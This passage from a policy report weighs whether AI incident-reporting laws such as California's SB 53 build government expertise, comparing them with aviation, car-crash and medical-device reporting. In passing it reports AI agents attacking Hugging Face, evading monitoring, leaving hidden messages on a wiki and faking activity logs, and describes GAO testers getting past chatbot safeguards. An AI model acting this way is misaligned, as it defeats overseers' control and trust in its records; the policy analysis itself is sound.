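The history of finance gives some reason for caution. Sayidali and colleagues describe how the collapse of Enron led to whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and how Congress added more in the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis. The Sarbanes-Oxley protections did not prevent the 2008 crisis, though they may have prevented smaller disasters. This history also gives some support to starting with an imperfect law, since Congress later improved the protections, but only after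 another crisis.

There is little evidence from AI companies. As far as is publicly known, SB 53's protections did not prompt OpenAI to disclose what some of its employees had seen agents do in the spring. But most of those events probably fell outside the Act's reporting duty, so OpenAI may have had no violation that employees could expose. The deterrence argument applies most clearly when companies violate their frameworks or fail to file required reports, and nobody outside the companies can count how often that happens.

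The EU provides a rough test of whether legal protection matters to insiders, because its reporting tool opened eight months before that protection began. If protection matters, reports should have risen after 2 August 2026. The Commission could publish monthly totals without identifying anyone, although the Hugging Face attack in July would make any rise harder to interpret. Researchers could also survey employees anonymously about whether they know their rights and would use them, and repeat the survey as the law changes. Any internal documents that come out of the state's lawsuit against OpenAI could show whether managers considered possible whistleblowers.

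California may soon widen its law, which would allow another comparison. CalMatters reported that in November 2026 Newsom's expert panel recommended, among other changes, extending the state's protections to contractors and former employees. Covering former employees would remove doubt about people like Kokotajlo and Saunders, who had left before they spoke publicly. Critics had identified the gap in coverage before SB 53 took effect, so the panel did not need confidential reports to find it. CalMatters' account does not mention lowering the threshold for catastrophic risk. If the threshold stays where it is, contractors would be protected when reporting that a developer broke its safety framework, but not when reporting a danger that might kill 49 people.

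## Whether the rules build government expertise

Officials have to interpret the reports they receive from developers and employees. Suppose Cal OES received a summary stating that a model had tried to get round its monitoring in 0.3% of internal tasks. To use this figure, an official would need to know how the company recognised an attempt, what rate other developers see and how many tasks there were, since even this low rate would mean 3,000 attempts over a million tasks.

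In this section, state capacity means a government's ability to obtain, understand and use information about frontier AI. It has four parts: staff, technical skill, legal power and routines for handling what arrives. An office can have some of these and lack the others. For example, an attorney general with no engineers can force a company to hand over logs that nobody in the office can read. If an institute has engineers but no legal power, the company can refuse to give it the logs.

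The worked example about legislators assumed that officials read every report correctly. Suppose instead that they read each report correctly with probability s, and otherwise pass on a warning or an all-clear at random, with equal probability. The gain from the broad reporting rule is then 7.1s − 2.5. This is the full 4.6 if officials read every report correctly and about 2.5 if they read 70% of them correctly. Below about 35%, there is no gain, however honest the developers are.

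Defenders of modest rules expect the rules to build government expertise, because an office that has to process reports will hire people and learn by practice. But a reporting rule may instead require skills that only separate funding can provide. Determining which is true requires finding out how each government body got its expertise and whether it would have done so without the rule.

### California's emergency services office

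Cal OES has a proposed 2026–27 budget of $3 billion, with 1,914 positions, but about 80% of the money is for grants and disaster funding, and nearly all the rest is for emergency management and public safety communications (California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review, 2026). SB 53's reports go to one unit, the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which already shared intelligence about cyber threats and coordinated the response to them. The unit reviews what developers send, but the Act gives it no express power to make them answer further questions.

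Jonathan Snow, the Cal OES deputy director who oversees the centre, told legislators in August that it had opened a secure portal for reports but was still establishing standard procedures for responding to them, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). SB 53 had been in force for more than seven months. Snow also said that the centre had briefed developers on their reporting duties after the summer's break-ins. When the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, asked whether the portal had received any reports, he gave no number.

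Michael Chen joined the office as its first AI science advisor in June 2026. He came from METR, where he had advised developers on their safety frameworks and helped review one developer's assessment of the risk of sabotage by AI agents, according to the California Council on Science and Technology, a nonprofit that runs the programme (CCST (2026)). This experience is unusually relevant because his new job includes reviewing developers' assessments of risk from internal use. A second advisor, the engineer Justin Norman, went to the California Department of Technology, which is responsible for recommending changes to SB 53's definitions. CCST formally employs both advisors and places them in the agencies by agreement.

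Reviewing developers' summaries could take one specialist most of a working year. If five developers each send four a year and a careful review takes ten working days, which is a guess, the reviews take 200 days. Chen's job also covers incidents, cyber defence and coordination with other agencies. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched 141,000 of its own test logs to find the three break-ins it disclosed in July. No state office of this size could repeat that search, even if it had the logs.

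SB 53 seems to have created some capacity. CCST says one purpose of the placements is to support new AI safety laws, and Cal OES would have had no reason to build the portal without SB 53. But the specialist arrived five months after the law took effect, so the first quarterly summaries were probably due before he started.

Legislators also had an incomplete grasp of the law. A background paper for the August hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), described reportable incidents as those causing death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. Bauer-Kahan gave a similar list when she questioned Snow. Both lists left out deception by a model, the one category that might have covered the attack on Hugging Face, and Snow did not correct her. The omission made the state's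 decision that the attack was not reportable look more clear-cut than it was.

### The attorney general's office

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has the legal power that Cal OES lacks, and his office has used it to obtain OpenAI's admission of more than 80 losses of control. Some of the office's technical capacity appears to be a response to legislation. In late 2025 Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) connects these plans with the enforcement of the state's many new AI laws. SB 53 was only one of these laws, and others concern chatbots and children.

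California's SB 69 would have required the attorney general to set up a dedicated AI team, recruit or train legal and technical staff, and work with academics and other agencies. A committee blocked the bill on 29 August 2025, according to CalMatters' *SB 69* (2025). A month later, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which was meant to generate information about frontier AI but does not require the state to hire staff to use it.

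Bonta went ahead with an AI accountability programme anyway. He told Reuters in February 2026 that he was building it while his office investigated xAI over sexual images made without consent (Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026)). That investigation was an ordinary enforcement case unrelated to catastrophic risk, but it gave his staff practice in questioning a frontier developer several months before they questioned OpenAI.

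### The EU's AI Office

The EU offers the best evidence that a law can create an institution. The European Commission set up the AI Office in 2024, largely to carry out the AI Act. It said the office would have more than 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and technology specialists, and reported over 125 the following year. The office's starting budget was reportedly about €47 million. These figures cover the whole office, which also promotes AI research and use, so far fewer people assess frontier models.

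The AI Office also has the widest legal powers of the five bodies. Besides demanding information, the Commission can evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce a systemic risk and, as a last resort, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The Act also provides for a panel of independent scientists who can alert the office to dangers. However, the office's best-known products so far are the code of practice and guidelines on who must comply, which show that its staff can write rules but don't show whether they can discover things about a model that its developer missed.

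The AI Office is weaker evidence than it seems that modest laws build government expertise. The AI Act is a large statute with fines and powers over products, and the Commission needed a sizeable office to enforce it. A law that requires companies to submit a few short documents puts much less pressure on a government to hire.

### The British and American institutes

The United Kingdom built its expertise without a reporting law. In 2023 the government put £100 million into a taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute and, in 2025, the AI Security Institute. By its own account, the institute then had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. It has no power to make a developer hand over a model and relies on companies agreeing to let it test their systems, often before release.

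In May 2024 the institute released Inspect, free evaluation software that outside researchers also use. It has since published tests of several unreleased models, including the study that measured how often GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task. On 13 April 2026 it published an evaluation of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, six days after Anthropic launched a programme giving selected companies access to the model. Four months later, the Californian background paper cited this evaluation, which gave the state's legislators free information from a British institute about a Californian company's model.

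The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was founded as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed in June 2025. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024, a fraction of the British budget. It too tests models by agreement and cannot compel developers to take part. It has run joint tests with its British counterpart, and in September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. CAISI needed no agreement for this evaluation because anyone can download DeepSeek's models.

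President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that required developers to report training runs, but the American institute, which began alongside that requirement, kept testing models under a new name. This shows that trained staff can remain valuable after the rule they were meant to support is gone. Because an executive order is easier to cancel than a statute, the revocation is not evidence that reporting laws are fragile in general.

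| Body | Staff and money | Power over developers | Main results since 2024 | Source of its expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | 1,914 positions in all; one AI science advisor from June 2026 | Receives and reviews reports | Reporting portal; advice on the November proposals | Partly SB 53 |
| California attorney general | AI programme under way by February 2026 | Subpoenas and lawsuits | OpenAI's admission of more than 80 losses of control | New AI laws generally, and ordinary enforcement |
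| EU AI Office | Over 125 staff in 2025, across all its work | Information requests, evaluations, fines, market restrictions | Code of practice and guidelines | The AI Act |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff; about £66 million a year | None | Published tests of unreleased models; Inspect | Funding and voluntary access |
| US CAISI | Up to $10 million in 2024 | None | Joint tests with the UK; evaluation of DeepSeek | Funding and voluntary access |

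### What legal duties add

The public has learned far more about frontier models from the British institute than from California's reporting system, partly because California's filings are confidential. The institute also has more than a hundred technical staff, while California's office has one advisor, so the comparison mostly reflects their difference in size. If California had spent £66 million a year on voluntary testing, or the UK had passed SB 53 and hired one person, the result might have been reversed.

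Even so, the British case shows that a government can build expertise without a reporting law, and Cal OES shows that having such a law is far from enough. Staff at the UK institute learn by running experiments on the models. An official who reads a two-page summary gets much less practice, because the company has already decided what to measure and what to leave out.

California has access to similar skills nearby. At the August hearing, a scientist from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a federal laboratory east of San Francisco, described several test beds for AI. One scores AI systems on tasks in energy and industrial control systems and measures how much they could help an attacker. The newest makes a model show its work so human operators can check it, and uses models whose weights anyone can download. This expertise, too, came from funding and did not require developers to report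 anything.

Voluntary access has weaknesses that more funding doesn't fix. A company chooses which models to share, how early, and with what information about their training, and companies with the most to hide have the most reason to refuse. Cooperation may also depend on the threat of a law, in which case the UK has benefited from the prospect of legislation it never passed. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, which gave companies that wanted to avoid such rules a reason to cooperate.

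A test shows what a model can do under conditions the tester sets, while an incident report should show what a model did when nobody intended it. The British institute could have tested OpenAI's models for months without learning that some of them were leaving messages on a German wiki. Only the company or the wiki's visitors could have told it. A legal duty to report is most useful for revealing unintended behavior like this, provided the reporting threshold is low enough to include it.

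A law can also make an institute's evaluation a condition for releasing a model, so that the institute's funding and legal power depend directly on each other. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed federal framework centered on requiring CAISI to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it after a deadline even if the evaluation was unfinished. The Institute for Security and Technology concluded that the requirement would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". If CAISI had too few evaluators, the requirement would only delay release briefly.

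On this evidence, funding does more than reporting duties to build a government's understanding, while legal duties do more to obtain facts that companies would rather keep to themselves. A government that can do only one should probably hire experts first, since they can learn from public models and voluntary access while they wait for a law. This judgement rests on very few cases. No government has yet combined the British institute's staff with strong legal powers for long enough to show their combined effect, though the AI Office may come to do so.

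### The GAO's covert tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, learned about chatbots without a reporting rule or the companies' cooperation. In spring 2026, its investigators secretly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. They randomly assigned two systems to a scenario involving a mass-casualty attack with explosives and two to one involving an attack on the electrical grid, according to MeriTalk (2026). GAO released the report, dated 16 October, on 18 November.

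All four systems at first refused requests or removed information, and in some cases the company suspended an account. The investigators got past these safeguards and obtained usable information from each system in less than 12 hours of testing. They combined it with outside sources and their own experience to assemble attack plans, and used research, surveillance and expert consultation to check what they could not safely try. GAO judged the plans largely viable.

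These tests did not measure how much danger the chatbots add. GAO's investigators already knew how to plan an investigation of this kind, and a novice might have needed much longer or failed. OpenAI rightly asked GAO to clarify where the details in the plans had come from, since a plan built mostly from a library or the investigators' expertise would be weak evidence about ChatGPT. GAO pointed to its methodology and replied that ChatGPT had in the end provided information that someone could use in an attack. It agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to establish statistical significance or compare the systems.

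The tests still have advantages as a way for a government to learn. The companies could not prepare for them the way they can for tests they have agreed to. GAO had to learn about AI, but it already knew how to run undercover tests. Its investigators had spent years posing as members of the public in other fields, for example by applying for health insurance subsidies under false identities.

SB 53 would not have produced the same information. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice to an investigator harms nobody, so the developer has no critical safety incident to report and may not notice what happened. But GAO's method works only on products that the public can use. It could not have shown how a company's agents behave inside its own network, where most of the alarming incidents of 2026 began.

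### The movement of experts

Few people understand frontier models well enough to regulate them, and many of those who do have moved between government, AI companies and nonprofits. The Carnegie report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues names 18 writers and advisers, and its notes show that six of them had changed jobs by the time it appeared. Chen had gone to Cal OES, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the report, to OpenAI. Two others had joined Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder of AI safety work, and one had joined the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body.

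Staff also move from government to the developers. Both company representatives at California's August hearing had worked in public cyber defence, so they knew what officials worry about and how they talk. John Lindsay of OpenAI had spent nearly ten years in the field for the UK government. Kyla Guru of Anthropic had worked for the US cybersecurity agency CISA and for a centre that shares threat information among state and local governments.

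Hiring Chen gives Cal OES a large and immediate benefit. He has read the kind of document the office now receives and knows what a developer could have measured but did not. Training an existing official to the same standard might take years, during which models would change several times. A government that refused to hire anyone who had worked with the developers would have very few candidates.

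The same closeness could also make officials lenient. Chen may be reviewing companies that he used to advise, and an official who hopes to work for a developer later has a reason not to antagonize it. This is not evidence that anyone has gone easy on a company, and Chen's earlier employer, METR, has published findings that embarrassed OpenAI. Losing expertise is a more certain problem. If one advisor holds most of an office's knowledge of frontier AI and leaves to work for a developer, the office loses that knowledge and the developer learns how the state reviews its filings.

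Under CCST's arrangement, a nonprofit employs the advisor, who can therefore be more candid with agency leaders. CCST describes the aim as an independent scientific perspective. But the arrangement may make it harder for the state to retain expertise, because it keeps the advisor's skill only while the placement lasts. Cal OES could reduce this loss by having a permanent official work beside the advisor and by recording how it judged each summary, so that a successor could follow the reasoning.

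Cuéllar co-led California's 2025 report. By November 2026 he was Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, and he welcomed the proposals from Newsom's new panel on the company's behalf. His support may well be sincere, since he favoured outside checks before he joined Anthropic, but legislators can no longer turn to him for independent advice on those proposals.

### Dependence on the developers

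Governments also depend on frontier developers as suppliers. In June Anthropic started a programme that gives state and local governments credits and training for its models. Guru told the hearing that California was one of the first two states to use it, and that the state's security operations centre had found 40 vulnerabilities in a short time with Anthropic's standard models. Snow said that OpenAI and Anthropic offered California "a unique capability" to respond to cyber threats. His division therefore relies on these companies to help defend the state while also receiving reports about their failures.

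Using the models every day may make Cal OES officials better at their jobs, since they will have a better sense of what the models can do. It could also make them slower to press a company whose tools they need. Legislators face a milder version of the same problem. At an oversight hearing on SB 53 on 27 October, they promised a comprehensive package of AI bills and called on the companies to help write it (Leathley 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*).

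Rif Saurous, who works at the outside auditor METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the laboratories will want to keep working with them, CalMatters reported. The admission is credible because it goes against METR's interests, and the pressure concerns access more than money.

Bauer-Kahan sees a possible conflict of interest in evaluators signing contracts with the companies whose products they assess, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking for standards for independent evaluators, so much of the profession seems to want rules that would protect it from its clients.

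Newsom's panel proposed that the state license auditors, revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or expertise, and consider assigning auditors to companies. Assignment would address auditors' financial conflict of interest, but they would still need a legal right of access, which makes independence one of the strongest reasons for a legal duty. The Institute for Security and Technology goes further and suggests that a government could do the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new private industry, because there are only about five frontier developers.

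Either plan would require more skilled officials. A law that Newsom signed in September already requires the state's Government Operations Agency to designate verification organisations, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Agency staff will have to judge whether an auditor's tests are any good. The panel also proposed a surcharge on auditors' fees, but CalMatters reports that the money would go to a public computing cluster. None of the proposals CalMatters lists would pay for the officials who supervise the auditors.

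## What incident reporting did for later rules in aviation, cars and medical devices

The oldest reporting rules for frontier AI still in force, the EU's, are sixteen months old. Some other industries have longer records from which to judge whether incident reports lead to better rules. American aviation has had a voluntary reporting system for 50 years. Makers of medical devices have had to report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1984, and carmakers have had to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. Aviation is the clearest case of reports shaping a later rule. In the other two industries, reports mostly helped regulators use powers they already had.

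### Near misses in aviation

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic control instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake there and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. The pilots' association AOPA says instead that the airline, United, had reported the near miss, and that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said it did not know what to do with the information. A reporting rule would fix the problem in NASA's account, but it would not be enough in AOPA's, where the FAA already had the information and lacked a way to use it.

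The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in April 1976. The FAA helps pay for it, but NASA runs it, so pilots do not have to admit mistakes to the agency that writes the rules and can suspend their licences for breaking them. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report anything that seems unsafe, even if nothing went wrong.

They also have a selfish reason to report. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out the terms, under which a pilot who has broken a rule avoids a fine or suspension if:

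- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days.

The FAA can still record that the pilot broke the rule. A separate regulation bars the agency from using the reports for enforcement, except reports of accidents or crimes (NASA, 2016).

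A pilot faces no penalty for not filing a report with ASRS. But for pilots who have made a mistake that the FAA might discover, filing is a form of insurance, so it in effect benefits them. An AI company under SB 53, by contrast, benefits from reporting only if the burden is smaller than the expected penalty for not reporting.

Analysts at NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. Two of them screen each report within five working days, and an analyst may call the reporter to clarify what happened. They then remove anything that identifies the people or companies involved and destroy the original. NASA says ASRS has never revealed a reporter's identity. When a report describes a hazard that needs fixing, the analysts alert whoever can fix it, because ASRS has no power to do so itself.

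The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month at first and now generally receives more than 10,000. By April 2026 it had received over 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Many alerts concern small matters. After a 2023 alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted "X" that pilots might miss in bad weather. After another, the FAA corrected a chart that differed from the one controllers used.

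### The sterile cockpit rule

The best-documented effect of incident reports on a rule came in January 1981, when the FAA banned non-essential activity in the cockpit during taxiing, take-off, landing and most other flying below 10,000 feet. Officials had reviewed 475 examples of cockpit distraction from the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), dated July 1976 to March 1980, according to the explanation published with the rule, FAA's *Elimination of Duties and Activities of Flight Crewmembers* (1981). Airlines argued that their voluntary procedures already worked, and the FAA replied that hundreds of recent reports and continuing accidents showed otherwise.

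The reports also helped to settle whether the rule should cover taxiing. One commenter wanted taxiing left out, partly so that pilots could keep making announcements to passengers. The FAA refused, citing fatal collisions on the ground and studies of ASRS reports in which such announcements had distracted crews. This is evidence for the use premise because it shows officials basing a provision on what people had reported.

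The FAA might have written some version of the rule without ASRS. Accident investigators had already criticised the cockpit conversation that preceded the September 1978 mid-air collision over San Diego, and the FAA relied on that case too. The ASRS reports added evidence that distraction was common on flights that landed safely, which accident investigations could not show. One commenter asked whether the FAA had picked the reports at random. The FAA answered with a table of categories but did not say how it had chosen the reports.

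Reports also helped after the rule took effect. About a decade later, a reviewer writing in ASRS Directline used 63 of them to examine how crews still broke the rule, mostly unintentionally. ASRS cannot show how often crews break it, because nobody knows what share of distracted crews send a report. NASA also cautions in *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify the reports.

NASA also credits ASRS with a part in other changes, including collision-warning equipment and teamwork training for crews. NASA has an interest in the programme's reputation, and these claims lack the kind of record that exists for the cockpit rule. NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

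The cockpit rule came almost five years after ASRS began. On that timetable, it would be too soon to expect a result from SB 53 after eleven months.

### Crashes involving automated driving

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, ordered companies to report crashes in which automated driving, or driver assistance that both steers and controls speed, was in use at the time or within the previous 30 seconds. Much of this information was new to the agency. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, manufacturers reported quarterly under the older rules, often only after somebody had claimed a defect, and did not have to say whether the car had automated driving.

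NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version of the order, leaves companies little room for interpretation. It defines a crash as any physical impact that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. A company must report once it hears an allegation, even an unverified one. Failing to report can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations, compared with SB 53's $1 million per violation. NHTSA publishes the reports every month, but companies may ask it to withhold three items, including the written account of the crash.

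Companies reported 522 crashes in the first year, 12 of which involved death or serious injury, according to Open Road Law Blog's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safe* (2022). The agency now expects about 9,100 crashes a year, roughly 3,700 with driver assistance and 5,400 with automated driving.

Some of the reports led to investigations. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into about 2.4 million Teslas after finding four reports of crashes in glare, fog or dust while the company's "Full Self-Driving" software was on. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) says that reports on driver assistance have informed "numerous" investigations, but it gives no number and does not say which led to recalls. The order did not start the inquiry behind the best-known case, Tesla's recall of more than two million cars in December 2023. That inquiry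 began with crashes into parked emergency vehicles, some of which happened in 2018, before the order existed.

Companies do not always report incidents fully. In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company recalled 950 cars that November and later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for its incomplete reports. Cruise had little chance of keeping the dragging secret, because there were a victim, emergency crews and video. Incidents inside an AI developer usually lack these.

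### What the crash data cannot show

The expected number of crash reports a company files is m × r × d, where m is the distance its cars drive, r is their true crash rate and d is the share of crashes the company learns of. Suppose company A's cars drive 20 million miles and crash twice per million miles, and A learns of every crash. Company B's cars drive one million miles and crash ten times per million miles, but B learns of only half the crashes. A would file 40 reports and B would file 5, although B's cars crash five times as often per mile.

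NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that carmakers whose cars send back data automatically may report more crashes than those that rely on owners to tell them. It also notes that companies do not have to report how many cars they have or how far those cars drive. This makes comparisons with ordinary traffic easy to get wrong. Open Road Law Blog calculated that the 12 deaths and serious injuries were 0.000004% of all US road casualties. The correct figure is about 0.0004%, but neither figure is much help in judging safety without the miles driven.

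The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, tried to use the data to compare driverless cars with human drivers. IIHS (2026) excluded 25% of the unique records it examined because the car was not on a public road, a person was driving, or there had been no crash. It then excluded 78% of the rest because people don't usually report such minor crashes to the police, which left about one record in six.

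IIHS asked NHTSA to collect monthly mileage. The agency declined, arguing that the order is meant to give early warning, not to rank companies, and that investigators can ask for mileage when they need it. That argument is reasonable for finding defects, since four similar crashes in fog are worth investigating whatever the mileage. But a legislator deciding whether automated cars need stricter rules would want to know the crash rate per mile. OpenAI's admission of more than 80 losses of control has the same limitation, because the public does not know how many agents the company ran or how closely it watched them.

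### The easing of the order in 2025

NHTSA relaxed the order, effective June 2025. Companies now have five days rather than one to report the most serious crashes. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash solely because a car was towed, and many minor collisions involving automated cars are now exempt. The agency estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down from 31,319. The law firm Sidley judged in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* that the amendment "significantly eases" some duties but keeps the order's basic structure.

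NHTSA says it kept the kinds of report that had most often informed its investigations. If so, the reports improved a later version of the reporting rule itself. The IIHS figures support the agency on minor crashes. But the change was also part of a federal policy of easing regulation on automated vehicles, so evidence may not have been the only reason for it.

NHTSA dropped its one-day deadline because its staff often did not follow up for several days, and companies usually contacted the agency directly after a particularly noteworthy crash. The extra speed of New York's and Illinois's 72-hour deadlines for AI incidents will likewise be of little use unless someone in those states is ready to act on a report when it arrives.

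The amendment also ended a duty to file a report every month even when there had been no crashes. This was tedious for about a hundred companies, but it had an advantage that SB 53 lacks. A company that files nothing may have had no incidents or may have failed to report them, but if it has to state that it had none, the government can penalise it for a false statement. Monthly statements from about five frontier developers would mean some 60 short forms a year.

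In 2026 NHTSA refused requests to require reports of near misses, citing the burden on industry, but it plans to make the order a permanent regulation. The reporting requirement expires in April 2028, three years after the amendment, unless the agency renews it.

### Medical devices

The FDA has required reports for much longer, and its experience shows how little they can yield. In 1986 the GAO found that the FDA learned of less than 1% of device problems in hospitals, and that more serious problems were less likely to reach it. Manufacturers had to report problems, but hospitals, where staff saw the failures, did not. In 1990 Congress required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries too. This better law resulted from a study of what the reporting system missed, and the reports themselves could not have led to it.

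Congress also barred private plaintiffs from using a hospital's report as evidence in a lawsuit unless the hospital knew the report was false. A similarly narrow safe harbour might encourage AI developers to report.

The FDA later made a different mistake when, from the late 1990s, it let some manufacturers report familiar problems in periodic summaries that did not appear in its public database. In March 2019 the journalist Christina Jewett reported in Kaiser Health News that manufacturers had filed at least 1.1 million incidents this way since 2016. For surgical staplers, the public database showed 84 injuries or malfunctions in 2016, while the nonpublic summaries included nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. A surgeon who checked only the public figures would have thought the staplers far more reliable than they were.

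The exemption sensibly saved reviewers' time, but the FDA gave the public no way to tell that the figures were incomplete. Within days of Jewett's article, the agency warned doctors about staplers. It ended the programme that year, and in 2021 it put staplers used inside the body under stricter controls. The FDA had held many of the reports for years, so the timing suggests that publicity mattered at least as much as the data, although officials may already have been working on the change.

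California's annual summary of AI incidents could mislead readers in a similar way unless Cal OES explains what SB 53's narrow definition leaves out.

### Conditions for useful reporting

Five conditions help explain what the three systems achieved: a low reporting threshold, a recipient skilled enough to interpret reports, protection for people who report, power to act on the reports, and a measure of exposure, such as miles driven.

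| Condition | Aviation | Automated cars | Medical devices | California SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | Yes, including near misses | Mostly; needs a crash | Yes for manufacturers, including some malfunctions | No | Lower than California's, but needs harm |
| Skilled recipient | Yes | Yes | Yes | One specialist | Partly |
| Protection for reporters | Strong | None | Some, for hospitals | Confidentiality only | Confidentiality only |
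| Power to act | Yes, through the FAA | Yes | Yes | Very limited | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Measure of exposure | No | No | No | No | No |

None of the older systems routinely measures exposure, so reports can evidently be useful without that data. They can show that a hazard exists, but not whether it is becoming more common. The FAA still tried to identify a trend in a later report on electronic devices in cockpits, concluding from ASRS and a similar programme that reported distractions had not increased over three years. That is weak reassurance if pilots' willingness to report could have changed over the same period.

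Protecting people who report incidents matters most when nobody else is likely to find out. The order requiring car crash reports works without such protection because crashes leave damage and witnesses, the penalties are large, and the definition of a reportable crash is hard to evade. Near misses in the air are much easier to hide, so pilots need a reason to come forward. In this respect, most losses of control inside an AI company are more like near misses than car crashes.

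The EU meets more of the conditions than California, mainly because the Commission can act on what it learns, whereas California cannot order a developer to fix a model. Bommasani and colleagues recommended that California create a system for reporting harmful events, and suggested that existing regulators could often deal with the problems it revealed. This may work for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but no California regulator clearly has power over a model that escapes its test environment.

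California could adopt the missing conditions one at a time. Exposure data would be the easiest to add, since developers could state in each quarterly summary how many hours their agents ran and what share of that activity they monitored. A confidential system for individual employees and contractors, run by a body with no power to punish, would be closer to ASRS, but anonymity would be harder to protect. A pilot who reports to ASRS is one of tens of thousands, while a report about an unusual experiment at one of five companies might identify its author to any colleague who read it.

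### Limits of the comparison

Aviation, cars and medical devices all produce many small failures, and officials know how these lead to harm. It is easy to see, for example, why a distracted pilot might forget to lower the landing gear. The catastrophic risks that SB 53 covers have no comparable record, and researchers disagree about which small failures are warnings. If an AI agent leaves messages on an internal server, that might be an early sign that people are losing control of AI systems, or it might be harmless.

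Small numbers also make trends hard to detect. If a regulator expects 100 incidents a year and receives 200, something has almost certainly changed. If it expects one, it will receive two or more about 26% of the time by chance, assuming the incidents are independent. Under the present definition, Cal OES should probably expect much closer to one incident a year than to 100, so it would have to learn from the details of each incident, which SB 53's short form does not collect.

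AI models also change faster than aircraft, so a lesson about one model may not apply to its replacement a few months later. Unlike a faulty surgical stapler, they can also interfere with the evidence, as OpenAI's agents did when they faked parts of their activity logs.

The order of events is a more serious problem for defenders of modest rules. The FAA could ground aircraft and suspend pilots long before ASRS existed. NHTSA could order recalls decades before it required reports on automated driving, and Congress gave the FDA authority to review new devices eight years before manufacturers had to report failures. In each case, reporting informed a regulator that already had strong powers. California has begun with reporting and may add such powers later, but none of the three cases is an example of a reporting law leading a government to acquire them.

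## Whether the information changed later AI law

In November 2026 a California state report proposed licensed auditors, state safety standards and a power to shut down dangerous models. If the Legislature agrees, California will have moved from a reporting rule to direct powers over developers, which did not happen in any of the older industries. Defenders of SB 53 would then have the example they need, provided that information gathered under the law helped cause the change.

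Nothing public shows that the information changed later AI law. Officials justified their proposals with accidents that victims, journalists and developers had already made public, and most of the ideas had appeared in earlier bills or reports. SB 53 did help by giving officials a working law to amend, but a law that produced no information could help in the same way.

### From the veto to the Illinois audits

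| Date | Step | Evidence or reasons given in public |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | Objections to regulating models by size |
| 17 June 2025 | Expert report on frontier AI | Research, historical cases, developers' own accounts of rising capabilities |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | The expert report; developers' existing practices |
| 6 July 2026 | Illinois enacts SB 315, with audits | The Californian and New York laws as models |
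| August 2026 | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 | The attack by its own agents |
| 9 September 2026 | Newsom signs two laws on AI auditors | Long-standing support for independent testing |
| 18 September 2026 | Newsom orders proposals for stricter rules | Publicised incidents; calls from industry leaders |
| 27 October 2026 | Legislators hold an oversight hearing on SB 53 | Testimony; no published count of filings |
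| 18 November 2026 | State releases *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* | Dozens of incidents; concern about AI that builds AI |

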